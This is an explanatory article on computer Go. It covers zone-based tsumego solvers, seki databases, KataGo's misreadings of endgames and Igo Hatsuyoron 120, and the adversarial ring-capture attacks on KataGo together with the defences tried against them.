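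Tsumego Explorer was designed for enclosed regions, which the test positions lacked, so Shih and colleagues added stones to create them. ELF OpenGo also needed altered positions, because its network evaluates the whole game. Shih and colleagues attribute Tsumego Explorer's low score to the large area it still had to search. It might have solved more problems if a person had drawn each boundary as tightly as possible.

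The choice of problems didn't favour Tsumego Explorer either. None of them involved seki or ko, which Tsumego Explorer can handle and the new solver cannot. On at least one problem, Tsumego Explorer took 8,385 search steps and the program with both new methods took 27,276, although a step does not take the same time in the two programs.

The comparison fairly tests how well the programs solve book problems when nobody has carefully marked the area to search. It does not show that a program using zones and a neural network would beat the older one inside a small, well-chosen region.

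### Reusing a win in another position

A program with relevance zones can also reuse its results in more positions. An ordinary table of solved positions helps only when the whole board is the same. *A Local-Pattern Related Look-Up Table* (Shih, Wei and colleagues, 2022) describes a table that stores only the contents of the zone and whose turn it is. If those match, the program can count a new position as won, regardless of the stones outside the zone.

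The stored zones have different shapes and one position may match several of them, so the program arranges them in a tree to search for a match. At each level it looks at one point of the board, starting with points that occur in many zones, and follows the branch for black, white or empty. If it finds no match there, it goes back and tries the zones that do not include that point. It also skips parts of the tree that have not changed since its last failed search for the same position, which cuts lookup work by about 89%.

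Only about 2% of lookups find anything, but each success saves the program from searching everything below that position. With this pattern table, the solver solved 83 of the 106 problems within five minutes each, up from 68. Shih and colleagues then let the older version run without a time limit on the problems that only the new one had solved. Over all 83, the pattern table reduced the number of search steps by a factor of 4.74 and the average time per problem from 171 seconds to 34.

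The gain varied widely. The number of steps fell from 905,238 to 19,649 on one problem but rose from 5,171 to 76,411 on another. Stored wins change which moves look promising, so the program may search less useful moves. The overall factor also depends heavily on the hardest problems, three of which account for almost a third of the older version's steps.

The table greatly shortened the search on the problem that only the ELF network had solved in time. The older version with the Faster to Life network spent about 300,000 of its 373,086 steps on a move that wins, but only after a long series of captures. With the table, the program started on the same move, but the patterns it stored along the way also applied after a better move, and it finished in 12,566 steps.

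### Zones wider than the book's diagrams

In December 2025, Shih and colleagues published a closer look at seven of the 83 solved problems, which an amateur 6 dan had picked to show different kinds of behaviour. In two, the zone reaches much farther than expected. In two more, the solvers' answers differ from the book's. The other three contain rare shapes, some of which the network at first misjudged. Since the player chose the problems for being unusual, we can't use them to estimate how often any of this happens.

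In the first problem, Black has three well-placed stones and must make two eyes in a narrow space. Experienced players do not find this hard, but the solver's zone extends well beyond the corner. In one line, Black chases some white stones farther than necessary, and every point used in the chase becomes part of the zone. A different 15th move would have captured them in less space.

In the second problem, White lives because a move that Black needs is illegal. The zone is long and thin and includes points that the book's diagram leaves out.

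These zones are correct, but not all of the extra points are necessary for life. Each zone covers the points that one proof used, and another proof may use fewer. The zones still show how hard it is to mark the right area by hand. In the first problem, someone would have to know to leave some room at the upper right.

Lin and colleagues shrink zones by solving the same position repeatedly. After each success, their program bans every point outside the current zone, plus one point inside it. It then looks for a win whose zone avoids all the banned points, stopping after five failures in a row. On 10,000 positions from 7×7 kill-all Go, the average zone fell from 26.5 points to 22.8. Zones of 20 points or fewer shrank by only about one point on average.

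In the most extreme example, White answered four black moves in the first proof by living in four different parts of the board, so the combined zone covered the whole board. In the second proof, White lived in the lower left corner each time. Both proofs are valid, but the first zone would match only a board identical at every point.

### What counts as the right answer

In one of the disputed problems, Black is to play and live. The book lists only one correct first move and describes a second as a failure, because Black gives up two stones and ends with less territory. The solver without the pattern table found the book's move in 450,401 steps, while the solver with the table returned the rejected move in 50,212.

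Both answers are right if the question is only whether Black's group survives. The book also requires Black to keep the two stones, as a player in a real game would want to. Faster to Life doesn't reward keeping them. It trains the network to make a group live in as few moves as possible, and a small living group counts as much as a large one.

The other disputed problem is the one described earlier in which White may have to sacrifice four stones. The book doesn't mention the solvers' second answer. Shih and colleagues have published their solution trees for all seven problems, so anyone can check that White lives. They don't compare how much territory the two answers leave, so although the book missed a way to live, a teacher might still prefer its move.

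Problem collections differ on which answers count as correct. Tsumego Hero usually accepts an answer that lives by a small sacrifice or a seki, but its harder collections reject such answers if there is a better one. It normally counts ko as wrong, whether the task is to live or to kill. Anyone testing a Go program therefore has to state what counts as correct. A test that requires only life but takes its answers from a book that also counts territory will mark some correct proofs wrong.

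Shih and colleagues suggest telling the network which stones must survive, or how much territory the group must keep. The condition for ending the search would also have to change, because the program currently stops as soon as any of the stones are safe.

### Seki, ko and dead groups

The solver searches only for unconditional life. If a group can survive only by seki, the program never reaches a position it counts as a win. It may instead follow long sequences of capture and recapture that no sensible player would start.

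In *Solving 7x7 Killall-Go with Seki Database* (2024), Tsai, Wei and colleagues removed part of this limit. They listed about three million arrangements in which a white block encloses an area of five to eight points, with black stones inside and no white liberties outside. A program then searched each arrangement twice, once with each side forced to start. If the side that starts always loses, the position is a seki. They found 254,342 sekis in under eight hours, and the solver can now look them up.

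With the database, the solver took 482 seconds to solve an opening that had remained unsolved after a day. This was a favourable case, because Go experts had suggested the opening as one likely to lead to a seki. On two common openings, the time fell by 10% and 18%. Tsai and colleagues also sampled 10,000 smaller tasks from the first opening. When at least half of a task's final positions matched the database, the solver finished every task using the database, compared with 3.4% without it.

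The database covers only seki inside a small enclosed area, so it leaves out those whose shared liberties are open to the rest of the board. Tsai and colleagues tested it only on 7×7 Go, not on the full-board problems in Cho's book.

Ko is harder to combine with relevance zones because earlier moves and distant threats can give different results for two positions with the same stones in the zone. Shih and colleagues avoid the problem by accepting a win only if the defender can live without fighting a ko, and they leave other cases for future work. Kharma and Schintke's method, published in October 2026, makes stored proofs safe to reuse under superko. But it works with whole boards, and they describe the zone-based work on kill-all Go as a different problem.

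The published procedure also has more difficulty proving death than proving life. In all 106 test problems, the goal is for one side to live, and the search produces a zone only when that side succeeds. To prove that a group is dead, the procedure would have to refute every legal move by the defender, including those on the far side of the board. If the best the defender can get is a ko, the program is therefore likely to run out of time without giving an answer.

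## Where neural networks misjudge life and death

A solver that must prove its answer can use a network that is sometimes badly wrong, because a bad estimate only slows the search. An ordinary Go program plays without a proof, so any error that the search has not corrected by the time its visits run out affects the move it plays. Before 2016, these errors came mostly from the random games that programs used to judge a position. Since then, they have come mostly from networks.

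### Random games and safe groups

Around 2010, the strongest programs judged a position by finishing the game many times with fast, partly random moves and counting the wins. This works badly when a group's life depends on one exact reply, because random play often misses it.

Seki causes particular trouble. In the seki diagram in the first section, both sides must stay out of the two shared liberties. But a player who picks moves at random will sooner or later play in one, so many of the random games end with one side's stones captured, which neither side would allow in a real game.

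*Challenges in Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Müller, 2011) examines games that his group's program, Fuego, played against strong human players. Fuego was the first program to win a 9×9 game against a top professional. In two quick losses, White made two safe groups by about the tenth move, and Fuego took a long time to recognise that they were safe. One of the groups often died in Fuego's random simulated games.

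Suppose that White has two safe groups and that each dies in a quarter of the random games, independently of the other. Both then survive in 0.75², or about 56%, of the games. If White needs both groups to win, the program gives White a 56% chance in a game that White has already won. Playing more random games does not correct this error, because the estimate only settles closer to 56%.

On the 13×13 board, several such errors favoured Fuego, and its estimate of the score was about 20 points off. Müller described the outcome of capturing races in the random games as "mostly random". Fuego's search also made mistakes. In one 9×9 game against a 9 dan, Fuego was winning until it lost a capturing race with move 40, because its search had concentrated on too few moves and missed the crucial ones deep in the fight.

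To test for these weaknesses, Müller and Aja Huang, who later worked on AlphaGo, built a set of 9×9 positions, 20 with a seki and 15 with two safe groups. When Aja Huang invited other programmers to try it, he reported that Fuego, Pachi, Many Faces of Go and GNU Go had all failed in many cases.

### What a value network averages

A value network works without the random games, but its estimate v is still a kind of average, because training makes (z − v)² small, where z is the actual result.

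Imagine that a network cannot tell two kinds of corner apart. In 99 of every 100 training games the corner is ordinary and White wins, so z is 1. In the other game a sacrifice saves Black's group and White loses, so z is −1. The single estimate with the smallest average error is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.98

The network therefore gives White 0.98 in both cases, which is almost as wrong as possible in the rare one. Learning to tell the two corners apart would reduce the average squared error by only about 0.04, whereas a single completely wrong answer has a squared error of 4. So training does little to correct the mistake, even though the whole group's survival depends on reading the corner correctly. The two corners may differ by one outside liberty, as in the two-by-three rectangle.

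### How search corrects an estimate

Searching further helps because the result usually becomes clearer as the fight goes on. But the search rates a move by an average, and wrong estimates from early on stay in it. If the first k visits give White 0.99 and every later visit correctly gives −1, the average after n visits is

−1 + 1.99 × k/n

It falls below zero once n is about twice k, but reaches −0.95 only when n is about 40 times k. If the first ten visits are misleading, that takes about 400 visits in all.

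The search must also choose the right move often enough. KataGo's rule, described earlier, gives an untried move with policy probability P a bonus of 1.1 × P × √N after N visits. If the favourite's average is 0.2 higher than the value the program assumes for the untried move, and we ignore the favourite's own small bonus, a move with P = 0.001 gets its first visit when N reaches about 33,000, and a move with P = 0.01 gets its first visit after a few hundred. If the network then misjudges the position after the correct move, the program may not try that move again for a long time.

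*Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022) mentions earlier work in which the policy network gave famous tesuji, or brilliant tactical moves, a probability of almost 0. Most people find these moves hard too.

Errors in the policy and value networks can reinforce each other. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) describes an AlphaZero program that lost Go games by passing at the wrong time. The policy network gave passing a very low probability, so the search did not consider it until the end. The value network then rated the pass as a certain win (1.0). In one case, further search lowered the value to 0.23, but by then the pass had so many visits that the program chose it anyway.

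A longer search sometimes corrects the mistake. In *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, Haque, Husna and colleagues describe a chess ending in which the program Leela Chess Zero at first selected a king move that only draws. It needed 12,000 search steps to switch to a winning move.

### Ladders

ELF OpenGo trained for two weeks on 2,000 graphics processors and beat professional players, according to *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020). Yet Shih and colleagues point out that it often mishandled ladders.

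Each visit adds about one position to the search tree, so reading a sixty-move ladder to the end takes at least sixty visits along a single line. Until the search gets there, the program relies on the network's estimate of an unfinished ladder.

Training may not help much either, because strong players rarely play out a ladder. The side that would lose it plays elsewhere, so a program that learns from its own games may see fewer long ladders as it improves. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* notes that a hand-written routine gives KataGo's network liberty counts, so the network does not have to learn to count them from the stones.

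### Under-the-stones play

Some of the clearest errors on rare shapes appear in the problems that Shih and colleagues examined in December 2025. In one, a classic from the *Xuanxuan Qijing*, White must sacrifice three stones in the corner to live. The policy network gave the correct first move a probability of 0.11, the second highest on the board. But after White played it, the value network gave Black 0.99, although White can live. The search took 22,992 steps to lower Black's value to −0.95 with the table of stored patterns, and 251,137 without it. The policy network's reasonable probability for the first move likely helped, because it kept the search returning to a move that at first looked lost.

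In another problem, Black lives through two under-the-stones sequences. The network rated White's position at 0.99 after the first move of the solution. After the second, it rated Black's position at −0.61, which was less extreme but still wrong. The solver needed 46,557 steps with the table and 522,342 without it.

In a third problem, the main error was in the policy. At Black's third turn, the network gave a slow winning move a probability of 0.24 and a faster one 0.13. That difference, less than a factor of two, was enough to send the solver without the table on the long detour described in the previous section.

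This network was small, with 5 blocks of layers and 64 channels, which are the features it computes at each point. It learned from 2.5 million games that started from 2,946 life-and-death problems. KataGo's networks are often much larger and learn mainly from whole games, so we can't infer from these cases how often KataGo would make the same mistakes. Shih and colleagues suspect that under-the-stones play was too rare in the training data. They suggest adding more examples but have not yet tested this.

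### KataGo against perfect play

Counting a strong program's errors requires positions with known answers. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KATAGO*, used endgame puzzles in which most of the board is settled and the rest divides into small separate areas. An exact solver can work out each area and combine the results. In the original puzzles, White moves first and can win by half a point, so a one-point mistake loses the game. These puzzles are not life-and-death problems, but they require equally exact reading.

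Husna and Müller began with 22 puzzles from Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe's book *Mathematical Go*, and used modified versions with boundaries that the solver could prove safe. Perfect play from nine of the modified puzzles gave another 126 positions. Simplified versions of one large puzzle gave 371 more. They tested a strong KataGo network with 18 blocks and 384 channels and a weak one with 6 blocks and 96 channels. The table shows how often each chose a winning or otherwise optimal move, averaged over five runs:

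| Positions | Weak, no search | Weak, 100 visits | Strong, no search | Strong, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original puzzles (22) | 40.0% | 43.6% | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Modified puzzles (22) | 35.5% | 40.9% | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Perfect games (126) | 78.4% | 84.0% | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Simplified puzzle (371) | 95.8% | 97.4% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The high scores in the last two rows are partly due to easier positions, many of which have four to ten correct moves. Most of the puzzles in the first two rows have only one or two. On those harder puzzles, the strong network with 100 visits was wrong about a quarter of the time.

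Husna and Müller then doubled the search ten times, up to 102,400 visits. The weak network improved steadily but reached only about 60% on the original and modified puzzles. The strong network improved at first and then got worse. Each set has only 22 puzzles, so one changed answer moves the score by 4.5 percentage points, and the decline is weak evidence that more search generally lowers accuracy. But several puzzles stayed unsolved even at 102,400 visits.

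In one position, White has a single winning move. The policy network gave it a probability of 10%, and gave three losing moves 35%, 17% and 11%. Even with more than 200,000 visits, KataGo never chose the winning move. It put White's chances at 30–34%, although White wins with perfect play. The low policy probability can't fully explain this, since 10% is enough for a move to get visits early. The winning move's value rose and then fell, and after 25,600 visits nearly all further visits went to a losing move. The network's estimates further down the tree were too inaccurate to distinguish the winning move from the losing ones.

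KataGo failed differently on a puzzle with 29 separate areas. It began to choose one of the four winning moves at around 1,600 visits but switched to a losing move when it searched further. It rated both winning and losing moves highly.

KataGo also played White against the exact solver from 120 positions that White should win. It won 109 games, while the solver won all 120 when it played White. *Analyzing KataGo* (Husna, 2024) lists 100 visits per move for KataGo in these matches, but the later paper lists 500. One of KataGo's losses came from a simple 9×9 position with long corridors, narrow open strips in which several moves have nearly the same value. According to Husna and Müller, the network has not learned the exact order of these values and often prefers a simple capture that is worth slightly less.

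### The hardest problem

Problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyoron* has unusual shapes and requires exact counting. Huge groups race to capture each other without a liberty to spare, and an early choice can matter 100 moves later. The position also leads to a hanezeki, a rare form of seki from which a tail of stones extends across the centre of the board.

Wu described his attempt at the problem in a 2019 post on the blog of the trading firm Jane Street. As far as he knew, every earlier program, including KataGo at the time, had almost completely failed to understand the position. The position exposed two known weaknesses of such programs, large-scale fights and unfamiliar shapes. *AI & Igo Hatsuyoron 120* (Cassandra, 2019) showed a game in which a program handled the growing tail correctly for a while and then went wrong. Cassandra is the forum name of Thomas Redecker, one of the three amateurs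 who later announced the probable solution.

Wu trained KataGo on the problem for a week, using 28 graphics processors and starting from its strongest network:

- About 70% of the games it played against itself started from positions in the problem. The other 30% were ordinary games, which helped to preserve its general skill.
- Of the games from the problem, about a sixth began at the starting position. The rest began at later positions, taken from human analysis and from lines that KataGo had preferred early in the training. Igo Hatsuyōron 120 (2019) puts the number of positions from the amateurs' website at over 18,000.
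- Wu did not tell KataGo which moves the analysts thought best.
- In each starting position, he gave one side enough extra points to make the game even by KataGo's own estimate. A one-point mistake could then lose the game.

The last step made training sensitive to small mistakes that would not normally change the winner.

KataGo changed its preferred line many times during the week and only in the last few days rediscovered the guzumi, a strange-looking move that Redecker had found earlier. Igo Hatsuyôron 120's *My Guzumi* (2022) explains that the move destroys some of White's territory without hurting Black in the main race. Black loses a direct liberty, but White must play an extra preparatory move before capturing, so the count stays the same.

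Redecker offers two possible reasons why KataGo found the guzumi so late. It had probably already found better moves for White on the left side, so the guzumi gained Black only one point overall, too little to change the winner. For much of the training, it also rated a different line involving a ko as a success for Black, and that line works only if Black has not played the guzumi. Both explanations are plausible, but he did not test them by repeating the training.

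The best human line ended with Black winning by 3 points. KataGo suggested three new moves and estimated that White would win by 2 points, or at least by 1. The margin was uncertain because KataGo did not yet support Japanese rules, which can change the result by one point.

In a few lines, the network's estimates were still far from the result it got by playing on, and in others it needed tens of thousands of search steps to settle on what seemed to be the right move. Cassandra (2019), in *KataGo @ Igo Hatsuyoron 120*, warned readers not to treat the findings as a new solution. He also thought no program could have found a complete line without the earlier work of the professional Fujisawa Hideyuki and his study group.

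The later 11-month run used much less hardware. In *KataGo @ Igo Hatsuyoron 120*, Friday9i says he trained the network mostly on two consumer graphics cards. He regularly sent new versions to Redecker, who knew the problem well. Redecker looked for mistakes and sent back positions, which supplied many of the starting points for KataGo's practice games. The run found a one-point win for White, assuming that White moved first in the game leading up to the problem. If White instead captured a black stone before the problem begins, Igo Hatsuyôron 120 gives the margin as two points.

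Redecker has since trained another network by a different method. Igo Hatsuyôron 120's *The Non-Main-Semeai Solutions* (2026) reports that the two networks reach the same result and both favor the main capturing race. Matches between them have also produced lines that avoid this race, some of which now appear to reach the same score.

The two networks still differ on details. Igo Hatsuyôron 120's *News From the Main Semeai World* (2026) describes a move that Redecker's network often plays for White and the other network rates as clearly good for Black. His network also found a new defence in the upper right corner, but learned only through losses that it requires a particular exchange of moves in the hanezeki first. The networks' agreement on the score makes an error less likely, but neither has produced a solution tree, and they are not fully independent. Both are versions of KataGo, and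 Redecker used one to find the other's mistakes.

### Do rare examples explain the errors?

After a week of training on the problem in 2019, KataGo found moves that it had previously missed, which is good evidence that experience matters. But many of the practice games started deep into the fight, so KataGo also learned about results that had been too far ahead to search. The improvement could have come from seeing unusual shapes more often, from starting nearer the end, or from both.

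A later experiment separates these explanations better. In Igo Hatsuyôron 120's *Black's Missing 71st Stone* (2022), Redecker removed one black stone from the upper right corner. From the starting position, KataGo defended that corner in its usual way, which now lost White a point. When he gave it the position after the first 76 moves, it found the correct defence. The corner was equally unfamiliar both times, so KataGo's mistake seems to have come from how far away the result was. He saw the same pattern after replacing the black stone with a white one. These are only two variations on one very unusual problem, but they show that an unfamiliar shape does not always explain KataGo's mistakes.

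Programs also make errors in 9×9 openings, which are much more familiar to them. The KataGo project publishes books of analysed openings, built with a network tuned for that board. In February 2026 it enlarged them by about 70%. The extra analysis found missed moves and changed the verdict on various lines from a draw to a win or loss, or the reverse.

Rarity probably doesn't explain the endgame errors either. Corridors are common in real games, although puzzles that balance so many of them to within half a point are rare. Training may not have taught the network such small differences, since any winning move leads to the same result. Husna and Müller also tested 125 of the positions from perfect games. With 100 visits, the strong network chose a winning or otherwise optimal move 97.6% of the time, but the move that improved the position most only 85% of the time.

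In *KataGo @ Igo Hatsuyoron 120*, Spight suggests another reason for programs' relative weakness at capturing races, which is that they cannot count as people do. KataGo's network receives liberty counts, but a simple count can mislead in a race, as with the five-point eye worth eight liberties. A person can apply a formula to a new position, while the network must have learned something equivalent from examples. This explanation fits KataGo's trouble with Problem 120, but Spight gives no experiment to support it.

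Neural networks can make mistakes even when the shape isn't difficult. According to *Analyzing KataGo*, *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* caused KataGo to make serious errors by adding one or two meaningless stones to positions. It found examples in at least 58% of the games selected, including mistakes that ordinary human players could recognise. Although the altered positions were new to both people and KataGo, a person could see that the added stones made no difference, while KataGo's evaluation changed.

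## Why programs misjudge groups that form a ring

Most of KataGo's errors are hard to cause on purpose, but one shape reliably produces them. When a group forms a ring around enemy stones, strong programs tend to rate it as safe, often until the opponent is about to capture it, even though amateurs easily see the danger.

In this small example X is Black, O is White, the top row is the edge of the board, and the outer white stones are safe:

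```
O X X X X X O
O X O O O X O
O X O a O X b
O X O O O X O
O X X X X X O
O O O O O O O
```

The ring is a single block of sixteen black stones whose only liberty is b. The eight white stones inside it also have only one liberty, a. If White moves first, White plays b and captures the whole ring. If Black moves first, Black plays a, captures the eight stones and has plenty of room for two eyes. In a real game the ring is usually larger and both sides have more liberties, but the defence is much the same. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that a person can capture the inner group before the ring runs out of liberties.

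### Training an opponent against a fixed KataGo

Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues did not know about this weakness when they began the work in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained a second program, the attacker, only to beat one fixed version of KataGo from June 2022. The training resembled KataGo's own, with three changes:

- The attacker played against KataGo instead of itself, and learned only from its own turns.
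- When its search reached one of KataGo's turns, it took the move from KataGo's network. It could use the network's outputs but had no access to its internal weights.
- It started from a random network and faced an early, weak KataGo. Once it was winning often enough, it moved on to a later version, and then to the final version with more and more search, up to 131,072 visits.

The first attacker won by leading KataGo to pass too early, when the scoring rules for computer games gave the attacker more points. The team added a rule, based on Benson's test, that stopped KataGo from passing while its moves could still matter. The first attacker then lost every game, so the team trained a new one against the patched program. For a time, the new attacker won by capturing large groups that had run short of liberties. It began to rely mostly on rings only about halfway through its training.

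The finished attacker used 600 visits per move. It won these shares of its games:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a good home computer. The team estimates that training the attacker took about 14% of the computation that went into KataGo.

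The attacker is otherwise a poor player. A novice on the team beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server it ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. It beats KataGo only because KataGo misjudges the positions the attacker sets up.

Wang and colleagues describe a typical game in which KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. The attacker gave up a small group in one corner, let KataGo surround it, and then spent more than 100 moves surrounding KataGo's ring of stones from outside. KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move as late as move 189. In such games, its estimate usually stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, sometimes until one move before.

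### Why more search helps so little

A Go expert on the team reviewed ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits and found the last position in each where it could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of the ten positions. But these games were against an earlier version of the attacker, and the final version sets deeper traps. The team also took five similar positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits. Even with a billion visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all five.

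Yet the traps are fairly short. In 25 games that KataGo lost with ten million visits, its last chance came on average about eight moves before the capture. Even a billion visits cover almost none of the possible lines of that length, so the search depends on the network to choose the right ones. If the network rates the ring as safe, moves that defend it seem to waste a turn. A person looks mainly at moves near the ring and can often count liberties instead of doing most of the reading.

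### People and other programs

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert and an amateur player, learned the method from the attacker's game records. He lets the program form a ring around a small group of his stones, then surrounds the ring and makes its capture certain before the program defends. He also has to keep enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game.

Without a computer's help, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the KGS server, a version of KataGo that the team had not set up. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, although a professional would almost never lose with that advantage. He beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when they were using 100,000 visits per move.

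Others soon copied him. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) mentions wins by Go enthusiasts against the programs Sai and FineArt. A 5 kyu player, well short of expert level, also reported success, according to the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*.

The trained attacker did less well against programs it had not trained against. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. These results probably understate the weakness, because the attacker's search still used KataGo's network to predict the other programs' moves and often predicted the wrong reply. David Wu, KataGo's creator, says in the thread *Ars Technica article about go* that he had tested both programs on ring positions a couple of years earlier and that they had "tons of trouble" with them. Nobody had known that a player could bring about such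 positions in game after game.

### Counting the same liberties again

Wu attributes the error to the way the networks learn to count, which works on nearly every group but fails on rings. In effect, a network starts at one stone and follows the group in every direction, adding up liberties and eyes until the group ends. A large ring has no end, so the count goes round again and includes the same liberties more than once.

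A convolutional network, the type used in all these programs, could easily learn to count a group's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone. Each layer computes new values for a point from that point and its immediate neighbours, so information moves only one point per layer and has to travel along a long group stone by stone. If the stones to the east have three liberties between them and the next stone has one of its own, the network can pass a count of four to the west.

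For a line of stones, let l(i) be the number of liberties next to stone i, ignoring points that touch two stones. The count passed along in one direction is

R(i) = R(i − 1) + l(i), starting from R(0) = 0

At the end of the line, the count R equals the true total, T. A second count in the opposite direction can give every stone the liberties from both sides. A ring has no first stone where the count can start from zero, so the same liberties are added again on each lap, and after k laps the count is k × T. In the diagram, T is 1 and a lap takes sixteen steps, so after three laps the count would be three, although the doomed ring has only one liberty.

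A correct method would have to track where each count began or which stones it had already covered. This is harder to learn, and training rarely requires it. Wu estimates that large rings that aren't already safe for other reasons occur in fewer than one in a thousand natural games. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, are common, but they cause no trouble because a few layers can cover the whole shape.

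One reader objected online that this explanation must be incomplete, because KataGo solves simpler life-and-death problems in which a group has liberties inside it. Wu replied that this supports his explanation, because KataGo handles inner liberties well when there is no large ring and fails when there is one, so the ring must be what matters. He had also edited positions to break the ring while keeping the inner group surrounded, and the misjudgement disappeared. It made no difference whether the ring's liberties lay outside it or were shared with the inner group. Even so, he was only a little over 70% confident in the general explanation.

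KataGo's network receives liberty counts from a hand-written routine, but this explanation could still be right, because those counts cover only the liberties each block has now. To judge a fight, the network must also estimate eyes, connections between blocks and the liberties either side can gain, and it could count any of these more than once.

### Inside the network

Wang and colleagues looked for signs of the error in KataGo's internal values. They compared pairs of nearly identical positions, one with a complete ring and the other with a broken one. In one pair from a real game, changing the colour of a single stone broke the ring. The change did not affect any group's status or the best next moves, and it moved the score by at most a point, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

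At layer 26 of the network, two or three of the 256 channels differed across the whole board between the two positions. Earlier layers showed nothing similar. The same channels also differed between the original network and one that had since trained on rings. As a check, the team moved a stone in a position where the ring was already broken, and these channels showed no unusual difference.

This is good evidence that the network responds to the ring itself and not just to the difficulty of the fight, but it doesn't show repeated counting. Differences between the two networks began to grow around layer 21, so the channels at layer 26 may only be passing on an earlier error.

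### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022, Wu began to start about 0.08% of KataGo's training games from ring positions. He spent hours adding contrasting examples by hand, such as the same group with different numbers of liberties. The share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker soon won almost nothing, but attackers with further training succeeded again:

| KataGo network | New attacker's wins at 4,096 visits | With more search |
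|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits |
| December 2023 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| May 2024 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits |

Wang and colleagues trained the first of these attackers, and Tseng and colleagues trained the other two. Each row has a different attacker, so the rising figures don't mean that KataGo was getting worse. The attacker trained against the May 2024 network also won 35% of its games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, more than the attacker trained against the December network did.

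Training on positions from a known attack mostly stops it. After Wu added positions from the attacker in the December row, that attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%. The next attacker found a larger, longer ring that still worked, although such variations hardly change the problem for a person.

Wu, posting as lightvector, had expected something like this. He wrote that the retrained network had improved mostly on positions a few moves from the capture, and that the improvement would take longer to reach earlier positions. An attacker can therefore still succeed by making the capture certain further in advance.

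Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that needs no ring. KataGo lets the attacker capture two stones, as if it could capture one in return, but superko forbids the recapture. This attacker won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of its results, Wu says that the network's predictions in these positions don't change with the superko rule, which almost never matters in normal play. The mistake is only two or three moves deep, so search corrects it more easily. After KataGo was trained on new positions, the attacker won none of 200 games.

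The second defence was an arms race. For nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the new KataGo. In each defensive round, 18% of the games were against the attacker and the rest were ordinary self-play. With at least 16 visits, the later versions of KataGo usually beat every attacker they had already played. But the final attacker won 42% of its games against the final version at 65,536 visits.

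The team then trained another attacker from an early version that had not yet learned to use rings. Although it had not taken part in the intermediate rounds, it also learned a ring attack and won 81% of its games at 512 visits. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, so the defence made the weakness harder to exploit. The defence also seems to have made KataGo somewhat weaker overall, since the final version lost 66% of its games against the original network, with both at 4,096 visits.

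For the third defence, the team replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, in which any point can draw directly on information from any other. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, rates this program just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original attacker still won 2.5% of its games against it at 512 visits without any new training, and a retrained attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits. This suggests that the way convolutions pass information between neighbours is not the only reason rings cause trouble.

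*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a design that mixes the two types of network. The design did better on ring positions than a convolutional network of similar size, but according to Tseng and colleagues, it was still vulnerable.

The transformer result rules out the narrowest version of Wu's hypothesis, that convolutions alone cause the error. A transformer might still learn a faulty count if its training games contain few rings. The team's transformer was also trained far less than KataGo, so a larger one with more training might do better. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the cause, since a program that plays only against itself may never face an opponent that aims for rings.

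In later comments on *Beyond the Board*, Wu put more weight on the variety of ring fights. They differ in the size of the ring, the size of its eye, the status of the group inside, the liberties on each side and the possible kos. Ordinary fights vary just as much, but self-play produces enough of them for the network to learn, and what it learns doesn't carry over well enough to rings. Each new attacker finds one or two weak cases and keeps using them, so fixing those leaves many others. This explanation fits the failed defences better than a single counting error does, though both could be true.

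### KataGo since 2024

In May 2024, the KataGo project began releasing larger networks, which Tseng and colleagues did not test. In the summer of 2026, it also released transformer networks of its own. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights but gives no results for rings.

The strongest current networks may therefore be much safer, but there appear to be no published win rates for them against newly trained attackers. The old attackers would be a poor test because KataGo has trained on their positions. The change of design also does not prove that they are safer, since a ring attack beat the earlier transformer.

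### Does the cure need a link between intuition and logic?

The programmer Bram Cohen argues in *The weakness of AI Go programs* that the ring attack exposes a general limitation. He writes that the network supplies intuition about a position and the search supplies logic, but nothing connects the two properly. A person can work out a local fight, count the effective liberties and then change their opinion of the whole board. Current programs, he argues, cannot do this, so retraining can at best hide individual failures.

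The billion-visit test supports part of his argument, because the search had ample computation but didn't use it on the fight that mattered. He is also right that a search wastes effort when it reads independent fights together, as Kishimoto found when he split a region into parts. A person can read each fight once and add up the results.

But he overstates the separation. Search results do change a program's evaluation during a game, and the network learns to predict them in training. A missing link also can't explain why rings in particular cause the error. KataGo judges nearly the same fight much better when the ring is broken, even though its search and network are unchanged.

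Whatever causes the network to misjudge the ring, the mistake would matter less if the program calculated the race exactly and used the answer in its evaluation. KataGo already does something similar for ladders. A hand-written routine reads them and passes the result to the network, which Wang and colleagues say solved KataGo's ladder problem. Supplying liberty counts did not prevent the ring error, however, so the program would need to read the whole fight, including eyes, kos and protective moves, which is much harder than following a ladder.

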